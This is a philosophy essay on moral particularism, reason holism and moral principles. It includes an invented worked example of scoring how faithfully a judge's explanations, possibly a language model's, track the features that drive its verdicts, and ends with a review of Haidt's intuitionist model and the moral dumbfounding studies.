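Particularists can also state their view more generally, without weights. A factor is *separable* if changing it, with everything else held fixed, moves the ranking of the options in the same direction whatever the fixed values are. When reasons add, each is separable, so a weaker promise improves the case for telling however much the savings matter. When reasons multiply, they are not separable, because a weaker promise improves the case for telling if *s* is positive and damages it if *s* is negative. On this formulation, particularists deny that morality has separable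 factors. The formulation leaves open whether the savings reversed the direction of the promise or changed how the two reasons combine. This makes it useful to anyone studying a judge from outside, who can observe verdicts but not the directions of reasons.

### Principles that list their exceptions

The most damaging reply to Dancy accepts holism but denies that anything about principles follows from it. McKeever and Ridge argued for this reply, as did Väyrynen, who gives the example of a principle that a promise is necessarily a reason to do what one promised, unless the promise resulted from deception or duress. This one-sentence principle is holistic because it treats the promise as the reason and the absence of deception and duress as an enabler, so the promise counts in some cases and not in others.

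Holton makes the same point with a compost heap. Worms do best at a certain acidity, so alkaline material improves a heap that is too acid and ruins one that already has too much lime. Although the material's effect depends on what else is in the heap, a finite set of principles can still cover composting. One works out the ideal conditions for the worms and writes principles that mention both the new material and the state of the heap. Holton concludes that holism leads to particularism only if there are also infinitely many relevant considerations.

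Some well-known moral theories already have this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey mentions Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative and counts for nothing otherwise. Cullity points out that Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz hold the opposite combination of views. Both deny that exceptionless principles can settle moral verdicts, but argue that reasons do not change direction.

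Particularists reply that even if holism is compatible with principles, it would make them "cosmic accidents", because reasons would behave regularly only by luck if nothing about them required it. Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were simply being a pleasure without malice, pleasure would count in some cases and not in others, but a short principle would cover both kinds of case, and its truth would not be a matter of luck. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's book *Ethics without Principles*, argues that luck is a problem for the particularist instead. Suppose that in every case we can imagine, killing an innocent person counts against an act and nothing disables that reason. Either this is an astonishing fluke or it has an explanation, which Chappell thinks a rule could express.

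The argument from holism therefore fails to prove that there are no principles. But the generalists' reply shows only that an orderly list of exceptions is possible. In his encyclopedia entry, Dancy describes how attempts to write such a list tend to go. First the principle exempts promises to do something immoral, then promises made under duress, and the additions have no obvious stopping point. He expects that ingenuity will eventually run out, leaving a complicated formula to which nobody can think of a counterexample. Neither side could then be sure whether the list was complete or there were exceptions nobody had found.

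### One larger reason

Other generalists argue against holism itself. They say the usual examples describe reasons incompletely. If I promised to fix your bike, my complete reason to fix it is that I made an uncoerced and informed promise to do so, that fixing it is morally permissible, and so on through all the enablers. A *whole reason* of this kind guarantees that something counts in favor of the act. It can hardly switch to counting against the act, because anything that might have made it switch is already part of it. Hooker and Raz defend versions of this view.

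Cullity sets out Raz's argument before criticising it. Raz argues that nothing about value is arbitrary, so if enjoyment counts in favour of an act in one case and not in another, some difference between the cases must explain why. Holists place that difference outside the reason. But then something relevant to evaluating the act is not part of the reasons for or against it, which seems wrong if reasons are whatever counts for or against an act. Crisp's version appeals to the virtues. Lying is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not, and when it is wrong, the ultimate reason is its dishonesty, which always counts the same way.

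Whether two reasons count as the same depends largely on how one divides up the facts. In *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, Tsu considers a game of bluff, in which the fact that a statement is a lie may be a reason to make it. For Dancy, the reason is that the statement is a lie, and the game is an enabler. Someone who believes in whole reasons can say that the reason is "it is a lie in a game of bluff", which is a different reason from "it is a lie told to a friend". The two sides need not disagree about what any player should do.

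Dancy replies that someone who keeps adding conditions is no longer describing a reason, only guaranteeing that the description contains one somewhere. He says generalists have not explained why a consideration needs such a guarantee to count as a reason. He also doubts that Crisp's virtues always make an act better. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but the act need not be any better for it.

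Cullity's answer relies on the claim that what belongs in an explanation depends on what is normal. Suppose the trees beside a vineyard normally flower before the grape harvest and draw off the birds. If they fail to flower one year, that may explain the damage to the grapes. If they never flower that early, it may still be true that flowering would have saved the grapes, but it would be odd to include this in the explanation. Cullity thinks reasons for acting are similar, since a reason must be something a rational person could use to explain the act to herself. For example, I go to the pub because I would enjoy it. I might not go if it were imprudent, but in ordinary circumstances prudence is not part of my reason. Cullity also thinks Raz draws the wrong conclusion about what holists leave out. Malice does appear among the reasons, as part of the reason against a malicious pleasure, even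 though its absence is not part of the reason for an innocent one.

Another objection to whole reasons is one that the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Price. If a reason contains every condition it depends on, the same reason will seldom occur twice. It also becomes doubtful that people act for reasons at all, since the sister, for example, would have to be moved by a list of conditions she has never gone through.

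Hooker and Russ Shafer-Landau object more simply that the examples may not involve any change of direction. The sadist's pleasure might count slightly in favour of the cruelty but be massively outweighed. Väyrynen thinks that examples alone cannot settle this, because people who disagree about holism will also disagree about what the reason was. That seems right to me about the metaphysics, but we can still compare how ordinary explanations fare on the two accounts. On Dancy's account, "because I promised" can state the whole of the sister's reason, whereas on the other account it is always an abbreviation, even when nothing unusual is going on.

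### Does anything still count as a reason?

Berker objects to the combination of two particularist claims. If the direction of a reason depends on everything else in the situation, and no formula describes how reasons combine, he doubts that calling something a reason still means anything. He compares this with gravity in a simplified Newtonian world, where the force one particle exerts on another depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force is the sum of the individual forces. If each individual force depended instead on every other particle present, and no formula led from the individual forces to the total, it would no longer be clear what it means to say that one particle pulls on another.

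He then tries four accounts of what a reason is:

1. *A reason would settle the matter if it were the only relevant feature.* If this is what makes lying a reason against an act, it is true of lying in every case, so holism is false.
2. *A reason is something whose removal would make the act less right.* Holists cannot accept this either, because removing one feature may change what the others contribute. In Dancy's example, friendship is a reason to do a friend a favour, though it might be even better to do the same favour for someone who is not a friend.
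3. *A reason contributes to making an act right.* For this to make sense, Berker argues, the combinatorial function must be at least *quasi-additive*. Each reason must make a discernible contribution to the verdict, and a reason in favour must always help the case for the act while a reason against must always harm it. In the sister's case *p*³ + *s* passes and *p*² + *s* fails.
4. *A reason counts in favour of the act itself*, not of a judgment that the act is right. Berker thinks that the same difficulty returns, since these reasons must also combine somehow.

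Particularists would therefore need to know that the function is quasi-additive while claiming that nobody can write it down. Berker finds this combination odd, because most possible functions are not quasi-additive. It is like insisting that a number has an endless decimal expansion that no formula describes, but in which a 1 never directly follows a 0. He suggests that particularists might do better to stop talking about reasons and say that whole situations make acts right or wrong. But then they could no longer use the argument from holism, which is about reasons.

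Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that particularists do not need to know so much. Suppose that in some situations one adds the weights of the reasons, in others one doubles the weight of the reasons against before adding, and no finite rule states which method applies where. Reasons in favour still count in favour and reasons against still count against, even though nobody can express the whole function. Berker had anticipated such patchwork functions and shown that some make a reason in favour count against the action. For example, if one subtracts 500 whenever a certain reason in favour has a weight of exactly 10, that reason in effect contributes −490. Lechler answers that only some patches have this result and that particularists need not use them. They can also point out that reasons have counted in their own direction in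 every case they have considered.

However, Dancy appears to deny even quasi-additivity. He claims that two reasons on the same side can work against each other, and illustrates this with the joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Lechler thinks the joke fails as an example, since small portions of terrible food are hardly a drawback, and offers a bar with live music instead. We like live music, which is a reason to go, but the band is bad, which is a reason not to. Then we learn that the band plays folk, which we don't much like. That is another reason not to go, but it leaves us less unwilling than before, because we mind bad playing less in folk music.

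In an example with invented weights, the live music counts 2 in favour of going and the bad playing counts 5 against, for a total of −3. Learning that the music is folk adds 1 against but reduces the bad playing to 2 against, so the total rises to −1. Lechler distinguishes the *direct* contribution of folk music, as a reason against going, from its *indirect* contribution, as an attenuator of another reason. Only the direct contribution must match the direction of the reason, and here it does. This also fits Dancy's picture of practical reasoning, in which a person takes in one consideration at a time and may revise the weight of earlier ones. Berker's function, by contrast, suggests that a person first fixes all the weights and then combines them.

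I think Lechler shows that particularists can talk about reasons without contradicting themselves. In doing so, however, they accept at least one general truth about reasons, and part of their evidence for it is that it has held in the cases they have looked at. This is in slight tension with Dancy's advice that what a feature did in one case shows only what it might do in another. Still, the general truth is not a moral principle in the disputed sense, because someone could know that every reason pushes in its own direction without knowing whether promises, savings or anything else is a reason.

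### Room for exceptions

Several philosophers have looked for a position between exceptionless principles and no principles at all. Some particularists distinguish *default reasons*, which are reasons unless something stops them, from features that are reasons only when something in the situation enables them. Dancy has explained the difference in terms of what needs explaining. If pain is not bad in some case, something must explain why, but if it is bad, there need be no further explanation. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge describe the worry behind such proposals, that without them particularists would give shoelace colour the same status as pain and promises.

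Cullity has a related notion, the *presumptive reason*, and says more about when it fails. If an act would be enjoyable, or I promised to do it, or someone needs it, that is a reason to do it unless something undermines the reason. Usually the reason is undermined because the enjoyment, the promise or the need is itself directed at something bad. Enjoyment of harming people is bad, for example, and harming people is bad because there is a presumptive reason to give them what they need. The same short list of reasons therefore explains many of its own exceptions. If Cullity is right, much of the variation that holists describe is orderly.

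Holton defends what he calls *principled particularism*, the view that every true moral verdict may follow from some true principle, although no finite set of principles yields all the verdicts. Similarly, everyone has a mother, but no one person is the mother of everyone. Holton compares his view to Gödel's result that no finite set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic, which has not led anyone to think arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn.

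The difficulty is that further facts can overturn any moral argument, whereas a deductively valid argument stays valid whatever one adds to it. From "this is a killing" and "killing is wrong" it follows that this is wrong, even if the killing was in self-defence. Holton's solution is to add a clause, "that's it", both to the principle and as a separate premise:

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
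3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

"That's it" means that no other true principle, together with further facts of the case, supersedes the argument. One argument supersedes another if it uses all the same facts plus others and reaches an incompatible verdict. If the killing was in self-defence, the argument above is still valid, but its third premise is false.

The "that's it" clause threatens to make every principle true, however absurd. Take "if something is a killing and that's it, you should do it". To refute this, we need a case where one shouldn't kill and "that's it" is true. But we can always construct another argument by adding an irrelevant fact, such as that grass is green, to the correct principle against killing. This new argument includes more facts than the one using the absurd principle and reaches the opposite verdict, so it supersedes that argument. "That's it"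 is then never true in the superseded argument, and no case can refute the absurd principle. Holton responds that a principle padded with irrelevant facts is not a genuine moral principle, though he admits that the details are hard to work out.

Even if Holton's principles can be worked out, they are more useful for justifying verdicts than for finding them, because nobody can be certain in advance that nothing else matters. When the sister says "I promised, and there is nothing more to it", her father's impending loss makes the second half of her statement false. A critic can point this out while accepting her principle about promises, and Holton observes that many moral disagreements take this form.

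Lance and Little (2004), in *Defeasibility and the Normative Grasp of Context*, defend generalisations that have exceptions by nature but still explain things. On his blog, Levine illustrates their view with the generalisations that fish eggs turn into fish and that a struck match lights. Very few fish eggs become fish, but the generalisation concerns what happens in privileged conditions, when nothing interferes, and these need not be the most common ones. "Lying is wrong" could be true in the same way. Their view allows for more kinds of exception than Holton's clause does. For example, in a game where deception is part of the fun, there is no point in objecting to lies, even though no weightier principle supersedes the one about lying.

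Whether such generalisations count as principles depends partly on how "principle" is defined. Dancy says they do not, because a principle should determine and explain the moral status of every act and guide people even in exceptional cases. Chappell objects that almost nobody believes in principles of that kind, and that explanations need the weaker kind anyway. If I say that a man passed out because he breathed in chloroform, the explanation is complete, since chloroform usually does that, but if I blame honey vapour, a doctor will have further questions. The chloroform explanation relies on an unstated regularity, and Chappell thinks that moral explanations rely on similar ones. In later formal work, Knoks's *Moral Principles* uses a logic of defeasible rules to model principles with built-in "unless" clauses and, separately, principles that only specify what counts for or against an act.

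### How much of holism survives

Hardly anyone disputes that everyday features such as being funny, being enjoyable or being against the law count differently in different situations. Atomists accept this for reasons that derive from more basic ones, and dispute it only for the basic ones. I think the distinction between reasons and enablers is also defensible, although a determined defender of whole reasons need not adopt it. The distinction fits the way people explain themselves, and holistic principles like Väyrynen's use it.

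Holism alone does not show that morality has no principles. That conclusion also requires that the conditions on reasons never come to an end, and the examples do not establish this. But the challenge about faithfulness does not require that morality lack principles. Its second premise was only that good moral judgment does not rely on stateable ones. A list of enablers and disablers could be finite and still fill a thousand pages. Generalists would then be right that morality has principles, but the sister would still have to judge without them. Neither holism nor the replies to it establish whether the list is that long.

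Holism is also a reason to be cautious in moving from one case to another. Väyrynen warns that it may be especially risky to carry conclusions from the stripped-down cases philosophers like to real situations, which have many more features. This caution applies to explanations as well as verdicts. If the sister says she kept quiet because she promised, and next month treats another promise as worthless because her brother lied to get it, the second judgment does not show that the first explanation was false.

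## A worked example of testing a judge whose reasons interact

Dancy's example of an enabler is the absence of force behind a promise. It also makes a simple case for a concept-effect test, which compares each feature's effect on the answer with how often explanations cite it. The case and numbers here are invented. You promised a friend to water his plants this weekend. Nobody threatened you into promising, and the favour is slightly inconvenient. A judge, either a person or a language model, has to say whether you should keep the promise. Over many trials the judge says yes with probability 0.90. The explanation is always that you promised and that the inconvenience is slight.

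### A good explanation with a poor score

A researcher now changes each feature separately.

| Feature | Altered version | Probability of "yes" | Effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | You never promised | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1 |
| No threat | Your friend threatened you into promising | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Slight inconvenience | The favour is no trouble | 0.95 | 0.017 | 1 |

The effects are KL divergences, with the altered probabilities first, in units called nats:

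- Without the promise, or with a threat: 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.10) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51.
- Without the inconvenience: 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0514 − 0.0347 ≈ 0.017.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the last two columns. The first two effects lie 0.165 above their average and the third lies 0.329 below it. The mention rates lie 1/3 above, 2/3 below and 1/3 above theirs. Multiplying each effect's deviation by the matching mention rate's deviation and adding the products gives −0.165. Dividing this by the product of the sizes of the two sets of deviations (0.403 × 0.816) gives −0.5. Any other measure of distance would produce the same score if it also made the first two effects equal and the third smaller.

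On Dancy's account, however, the explanation is good, because it cites the reason for doing the favour and the reason against it, and leaves out only an enabler.

The missing enabler explains only part of the low score. A judge who cited the promise and the absence of a threat, but not the inconvenience, would have mention rates of 1, 1 and 0 and a perfect score of 1. If the judge left out the absence of a threat, the score would fall to 0.5. If the judge also cited the inconvenience, it would fall to −0.5. Mentioning a small reason therefore lowers the score twice as much as omitting a large enabler.

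There is some reason to mark down the inconvenience. Schroeder argues in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* that calling something a reason usually conveys that it is fairly weighty, since otherwise it would hardly be worth mentioning. A judge who cited the inconvenience without qualification might therefore mislead. But this judge accurately called it slight, and a mention rate doesn't record that qualification.

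### Counting the explanations of the altered cases

So far the mention rates come only from explanations of the original case, but Matton and colleagues' definition also includes explanations of the altered versions. Suppose the judge always comments on the promise, if only to say that you never made one, but mentions the threat and the inconvenience exactly when each is present. Averaged over the original and the altered version, the mention rates become 1 for the promise, 0.5 for the threat and 0.5 for the inconvenience, which raises the score to +0.5.

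Half of that rise comes from the inconvenience, which the judge no longer cites every time. The other half depends on the threat. If the judge did not mention the threat even when it had changed the verdict, the rates would be 1, 0 and 0.5, and the score would be zero. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the judge names a disabler when it appears. Particularists have no reason to object to that requirement. Someone who says that you need not water the plants, and doesn't mention that your friend threatened you, has left out what makes this promise different from others.

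The improvement is fragile, though, because it relies on the judge mentioning that no promise was made. If you ask whether to water a friend's plants, most people will not reply that you never promised to. A judge who cited each feature only when it was present would have a rate of 0.5 for all three. A correlation is undefined when one set of numbers does not vary, so this sensible way of explaining a judgment would get no score.

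Matton and colleagues counted only the explanations of the original questions. They did not expect or want a model to mention a feature that they had deleted. Where they had swapped a feature instead, they checked some of the explanations, found that these typically cited the same things as before, and skipped the rest to save costs. With that procedure, the judge in the example stays at −0.5.

That result depends on the researcher replacing "nobody threatened you" with a threat. Matton and colleagues also altered questions by deleting information, and for their medical questions they used only deletions. If the researcher deletes the sentence about threats, the judge will probably assume that nobody made any and still say yes with probability 0.90. The effect is zero, and the original explanations score about +0.52. If the researcher makes both kinds of change and averages them, the effect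 is about 0.26 and the score is 0.02. The score changes even though the judge and its explanations are the same in all three calculations.

Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, noticed the same ambiguity in Dancy's account. Dancy gives an argument with four premises for the conclusion that I ought to do something: I promised to do it, nobody forced me to promise, I am able to do it, and there is no greater reason not to. He says that in the absence of the third premise, that I am able to do it, the promise would give me no reason to act. Vorobej replies that this is wrong if "absence" means crossing the premise out, because "I promised" still supports the conclusion by itself. Dancy must mean that the promise would give me no reason if the premise were *false*. An enabler such as ability makes a difference when it is false, so a test that only deletes enablers will tend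 to miss them.

### The fourth case

The researcher has now tested the case without the promise and the case with a threat, but not the case with a threat and no promise. In this last case, your friend threatens you and you refuse to promise anything. Suppose the judge again answers yes with probability 0.50.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise** | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **No promise** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

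Each change alone lowers the probability by 0.40, from 0.90 to 0.50. Making both changes also lowers it to 0.50, rather than to 0.10 as it would if the effects added up, because the threat already stops the promise from counting and removing the promise then has no further effect.

Medical researchers meet this problem when they test two treatments at once. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the standard formula for an interaction between two factors:

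interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

Here the first subscript can show whether there is a promise and the second whether you were free from threats, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge's interaction is 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.40. In epidemiology, *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains the same quantity as a difference between two differences. The promise raises the probability by 0.40 without a threat and by 0 with one, so the difference between the two effects is 0.40.

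Changing one feature at a time gives three of the four probabilities but not p₀₀, which requires changing both. A second judge might think that nobody should do favours for people who make threats, whether or not there was a promise, and say yes in the fourth case with probability only 0.10. For this judge the interaction is zero. Yet both judges say yes with the same probabilities in the original case and in each version with one feature changed. If they also give the same explanations, they get the same score, and repeating the trials will not distinguish them.

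The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. The clinical-trials paper also describes interactions in terms of probability ratios and odds. If the promise and the absence of a threat did not interact on the ratio scale, the fourth probability would be about 0.28. On the odds scale it would be 0.10, the same as for simple addition. Neither value is near 0.50, so the two features interact on all three scales. In less extreme cases, whether the features interact could depend on the scale.

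Detecting an interaction also takes more data. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version. With that many, the standard error in this example would be about 0.08 for a single effect and about 0.13 for the interaction, so an interaction of 0.40 would be distinguishable from noise but one of 0.15 would not. There are also many more combinations to test, since one of their medical questions had nine features, which makes nine single changes but 36 pairs. They left joint changes to future work as a way to deal with features that a model can infer from one another, but the same changes would also reveal interactions.

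Moral philosophers have long used a similar method to show that a factor matters. They describe two cases that differ only in that factor and ask whether the verdicts differ. According to *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Shelly Kagan called these "contrast arguments", and many philosophers think they assume additivity. The paper's examples show why assuming additivity could be a mistake. A knife and fork are very useful together, but neither is much use alone, so the value of the fork depends on whether there is a knife beside it. A single contrast can establish that the promise matters in your case, but not whether, or how much, a promise matters elsewhere.

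### Context sensitivity and holism

It would be tempting to say that the fourth case reveals a holist. What it reveals is that the judge's verdicts are *context-sensitive*, meaning that the difference one feature makes depends on the others. Holism is a claim about reasons, not verdicts, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it depends on being able to separate reasons from the background conditions that affect them. Three quite different judges could produce the four probabilities in the table:

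- Dancy's judge treats the promise as the reason and a threat as a disabler.
- A believer in whole reasons treats "you promised freely" as one reason, which always counts in favour.
- A points judge gives one point for a promise and another for being free from threats. With two points it says yes with probability 0.90, and otherwise it tosses a coin.

The points judge is an atomist, and its context sensitivity comes entirely from the cut-off. In Berker's terms, context matters at the step from reasons to verdict, whereas for Dancy's judge it matters at the step from plain facts to reasons. The points judge's moral view is odd, since the absence of threats is no reason to water anybody's plants, but a language model could work that way.

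In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling examines how much simply adding up reasons can reproduce. In his model, each factor contributes its weight if it is present and the opposite of its weight if it is absent, and one ought to act if the total is above zero. With two weights of 1, the total is 2 when both factors are present, 0 when only one is, and −2 when neither is, so the model recommends acting only when both are present. If a total of exactly zero is also enough, the model recommends acting when at least one is present. Keeling objects that morality contains both kinds of case and an additive model can handle only one of them. A judge that only adds weights and applies a cut-off can look as if its reasons interact, which is the more awkward problem for anyone testing it from outside.

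No pair of weights can reproduce the pattern in one of Keeling's examples. Two switches control a bomb, which goes off only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and two villains are each trying to reach one of them. We ought to panic if exactly one villain succeeds, but not if both do or neither does. One villain's success would have to count in favour of panic when the other fails and against it when the other succeeds, but a weight has only one sign.

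A judge of promises could show a similar reversal. Suppose it said yes with probability 0.20, instead of 0.50, when your friend had threatened you into promising, and everything else stayed the same. The promise would then raise the probability of a yes from 0.50 to 0.90 without a threat and lower it from 0.50 to 0.20 with one. No points judge could do that, whatever its cut-off, as long as more points never made a yes less likely. A reversal is therefore better evidence for holism than a reason that merely disappears, but it still isn't proof. Defenders of additivity can say that the example misidentifies the reasons, and that the coming explosion, not either villain, calls for panic. A defender of whole reasons can likewise say that a free promise and a forced one are different considerations.

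It is also hard to tell a disabled reason from a very weak one. Schroeder discusses a familiar case in which you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and hurry off. You have good reason to believe that he stole it. If you learn that Tom has an identical twin, many philosophers would say that what you saw is no longer any reason to believe this. But if there is also a third identical sibling, concluding that Tom is the thief would be even worse. So learning about the twin apparently only weakened your reason, since learning about the third sibling weakens it further.

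A promise made under threat may likewise keep some of its usual effect. If it kept a tenth, the judge would say yes with probability 0.54 instead of 0.50. With 50 answers to each version, the standard error of that comparison is about 0.10, which is too large to reliably detect the difference.

### Does the explanation need to mention the missing threat?

If reasons are whole reasons, the judge should have said that you promised freely, so part of the low score is deserved. Dancy worries that such reasons would keep growing. Berker replies in his lecture notes *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) that it is hard to think of more than three or four candidates in any of Dancy's cases. Dancy's own list for promises is about that long. A judge could say in one sentence that you promised freely, you are able to keep the promise and nothing more important stands in the way.

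This would not fix the score. A judge who cited the promise, the absence of a threat and the inconvenience every time would have three mention rates of 1, and again there would be no correlation to calculate. The test would also miss most of the conditions. Your ability to water the plants matters as much as the absence of a threat, but the case never mentioned it, so the researcher had nothing to change. An enabler that the judge omits can lower the score only if the case happens to mention it.

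Vorobej doubts that enablers are a distinct category. He thinks the premise that nobody forced the promise can be read in two ways. It may itself be a reason, because having promised freely is a reason to keep one's word. Or it may be irrelevant alone and only strengthen the support that the promise gives, by ruling out one way of defeating it. He says it doesn't matter for his purposes which reading is right, but it matters for a faithfulness test, because the judge left out a reason on the first reading and only an assurance that the promise wasn't defeated in that way on the second.

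A better defence of the judge is that listeners normally assume nobody uses threats to extract a promise to water plants, so "you promised" already conveys that this was an ordinary promise. This extends Schroeder's point about relevance. If speakers mention what is worth mentioning, their silence suggests that nothing unusual has happened. The same convention explains why the judge must mention a threat when there is one, since silence would falsely suggest that there was none. It also supports counting the explanations of the altered cases, which show whether the judge follows the convention by naming the threat.

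The defence works only to the extent that the listener's assumptions about both the case and the judge are correct. You know that nobody threatened you. You also assume that a threat would have changed the judge's mind and that your friend's sex would not have. Such assumptions are usually safe when the judge is someone you know well, but the test was partly meant to find out whether they hold for a language model.

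Suppose the unstated condition is that your friend is a man, rather than that there was no threat. If you promised, the judge says yes with probability 0.90 for a man and 0.50 for a woman. Without a promise, the probability is 0.50 for either. The judge always explains that you promised and that the inconvenience is slight. All the numbers are the same as before, including the score of −0.5 and the interaction of 0.40. Your friend's being a man is formally an enabler, since it lets the promise count without being a reason to water anybody's plants. But no listener would assume this condition, and a woman who relied on the explanation would expect people to keep their promises to her.

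## How people find reasons for judgments they made intuitively

In the worked example, a table of probabilities showed what influenced the judge, so it was easy to see what the explanation left out. Psychologists who study people have no such table, so they must find out what caused a judgment before they can say whether the stated reasons match the cause. Haidt argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, most moral explanations are reconstructions, whether or not morality has principles. It is less clear how often these reconstructions are wrong.

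### Haidt's model, link by link

Haidt, a social psychologist, defines a moral intuition as the sudden appearance of a moral judgment in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval. The person is not aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning takes effort and proceeds in steps, at least some of them conscious. Haidt counts both as cognition, so he is not contrasting thought with emotion. His central claim is that intuition normally causes the judgment and that reasoning comes later, if the person needs it at all.

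The model has six links. Suppose the sister from the earlier example tells a friend about her brother's secret.

1. *Intuitive judgment.* As she describes the loan her father is about to guarantee, it strikes her that she has to tell him.
2. *Post hoc reasoning.* The friend asks why, and the sister searches for arguments that support the judgment she has already made.
3. *Reasoned persuasion.* She puts these arguments to the friend. Haidt thinks that if they work, it is because they trigger a new intuition in the friend and not because their logic is compelling.
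4. *Social persuasion.* The friend may also come to agree simply because she likes the sister.
5. *Reasoned judgment.* The sister may reason her way to a verdict that overrides her intuition. Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak. A strong intuition may persist underneath the verdict she states aloud.
6. *Private reflection.* She may imagine being her brother, feel his shame, and so have a second intuition that conflicts with the one she started with. She then follows the stronger of the two or lets a rule decide.

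Haidt thinks that links 1 to 4 account for most moral judgment, while earlier psychologists had concentrated on links 5 and 6. In his model, a person's reasoning therefore affects other people's moral judgments more than their own. Someone who has to justify a judgment builds a case for it, as a lawyer would, rather than looking for the truth as a judge would.

The lawyer's case may still be true. The danger to her father's savings may have triggered the sister's intuition, and she may then find that same reason when she searches for arguments. The model describes when and why people look for reasons, but not whether the reasons they find had already influenced their judgment.

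Haidt offered his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and much of his evidence came from research outside ethics. He meant it to describe how people judge, not to recommend relying on intuition, which can lead to disastrous public policy. He also warned that an interviewer who challenges every answer makes people reason more than they usually would, and that having to find reasons for an attitude can temporarily change it.

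### Julie and Mark

Haidt's paper opens with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. Most people immediately say that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding but then remember the contraception, or they suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, although in the story they don't. Many eventually say that they can't explain it but just know it is wrong.

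This description is based on an experiment by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), reported in *Moral dumbfounding*, a Lund University psychology department report that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The researchers defined dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". McHugh (2018) notes that the experiment had 30 participants and was for many years the only direct test of dumbfounding. When participants appealed to harm, an interviewer playing devil's advocate pointed out that no harm was done. The share of participants who accepted the siblings' behaviour rose only from 20% to 32%.

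This small study was influential. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) write that one of the main reasons for viewing moral judgment as intuitive is people's inability to give a rational basis for strong moral convictions. How often people are dumbfounded depends heavily on the story. In later interviews about eight sexual taboos, Haidt and a colleague found dumbfounding rates between 7% and 60%.

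### Reasons the interview ruled out

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants had reasons from the start and that the interview kept them from using those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would survive unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

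Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as the original study. Twenty-one disapproved of the siblings' behaviour, and most of these showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded. The interviewer insisted to 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of the 19 changed their mind. The average number of reasons that the disapproving students picked from a list fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

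The interview, however, changed what the students were willing to say far more than what they believed. All 21 still expected bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. Ten had also appealed to a moral rule against incest, which an argument about harm does not rebut, yet seven of these ten later said they had no strong reason. When the researchers pointed out such inconsistencies, most students said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm was possible.

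In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who truly had no reason for their judgment. They surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. To qualify, a student had to accept that the siblings' behaviour did no harm and hold that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students qualified, and only four of them had condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four withdrew the condemnation and another gave up the view that harmless violations are acceptable. A third said he had only meant to report the prevailing norm. That left one man out of 53 who kept a judgment he could not reconcile with his other answers.

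In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) point to the risk of harm, a reason for condemning Julie and Mark that the story doesn't rule out. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because of the risk he took, and Julie and Mark could not know in advance that no harm would follow. Across the experiments, people who thought harm had been more likely also judged the behaviour to be more wrong, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.64. But in the two experiments that also measured disgust, disgust was more strongly correlated with wrongness than risk was for five of the six stories. We can't tell from these correlations which of the two, if either, produced the judgments.

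Stanley and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 636 people. They used a version of the story in which Julie and Mark are first cousins, and a second story about a laboratory assistant who eats flesh from a donated body. Some participants read about three ways the behaviour could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read about three irrelevant ways events could have differed, such as the cousins travelling in Switzerland. Reading about possible harm raised the average wrongness rating on a seven-point scale from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the laboratory assistant. So risk can influence these judgments, though not by much. The experiment doesn't show that risk produced the judgments of people who hadn't been reminded of it. Haidt could also accept this result, since on his model someone else's argument can trigger a new intuition.

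### Having a reason and judging because of it

A person can have a good reason for a judgment without having made the judgment for that reason. McHugh, McGann and colleagues illustrate this in *Reasons or Rationalisations* with two bored friends. John suggests a swim, and Pat declines because changing, drying and washing afterwards is too much effort. John adds that there is a surfing competition, so the place will be packed. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. The crowd is a good reason not to go, and Pat accepts it, but he had already declined because of the effort.

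Royzman's students may have accepted their reasons in the same way. Royzman and colleagues concede that some of the students may have inferred the harm from their judgment that the act was wrong. Haidt had raised the same possibility about abortion. Opponents tend to believe that life begins at conception, but this belief could as easily result from their opposition as cause it.

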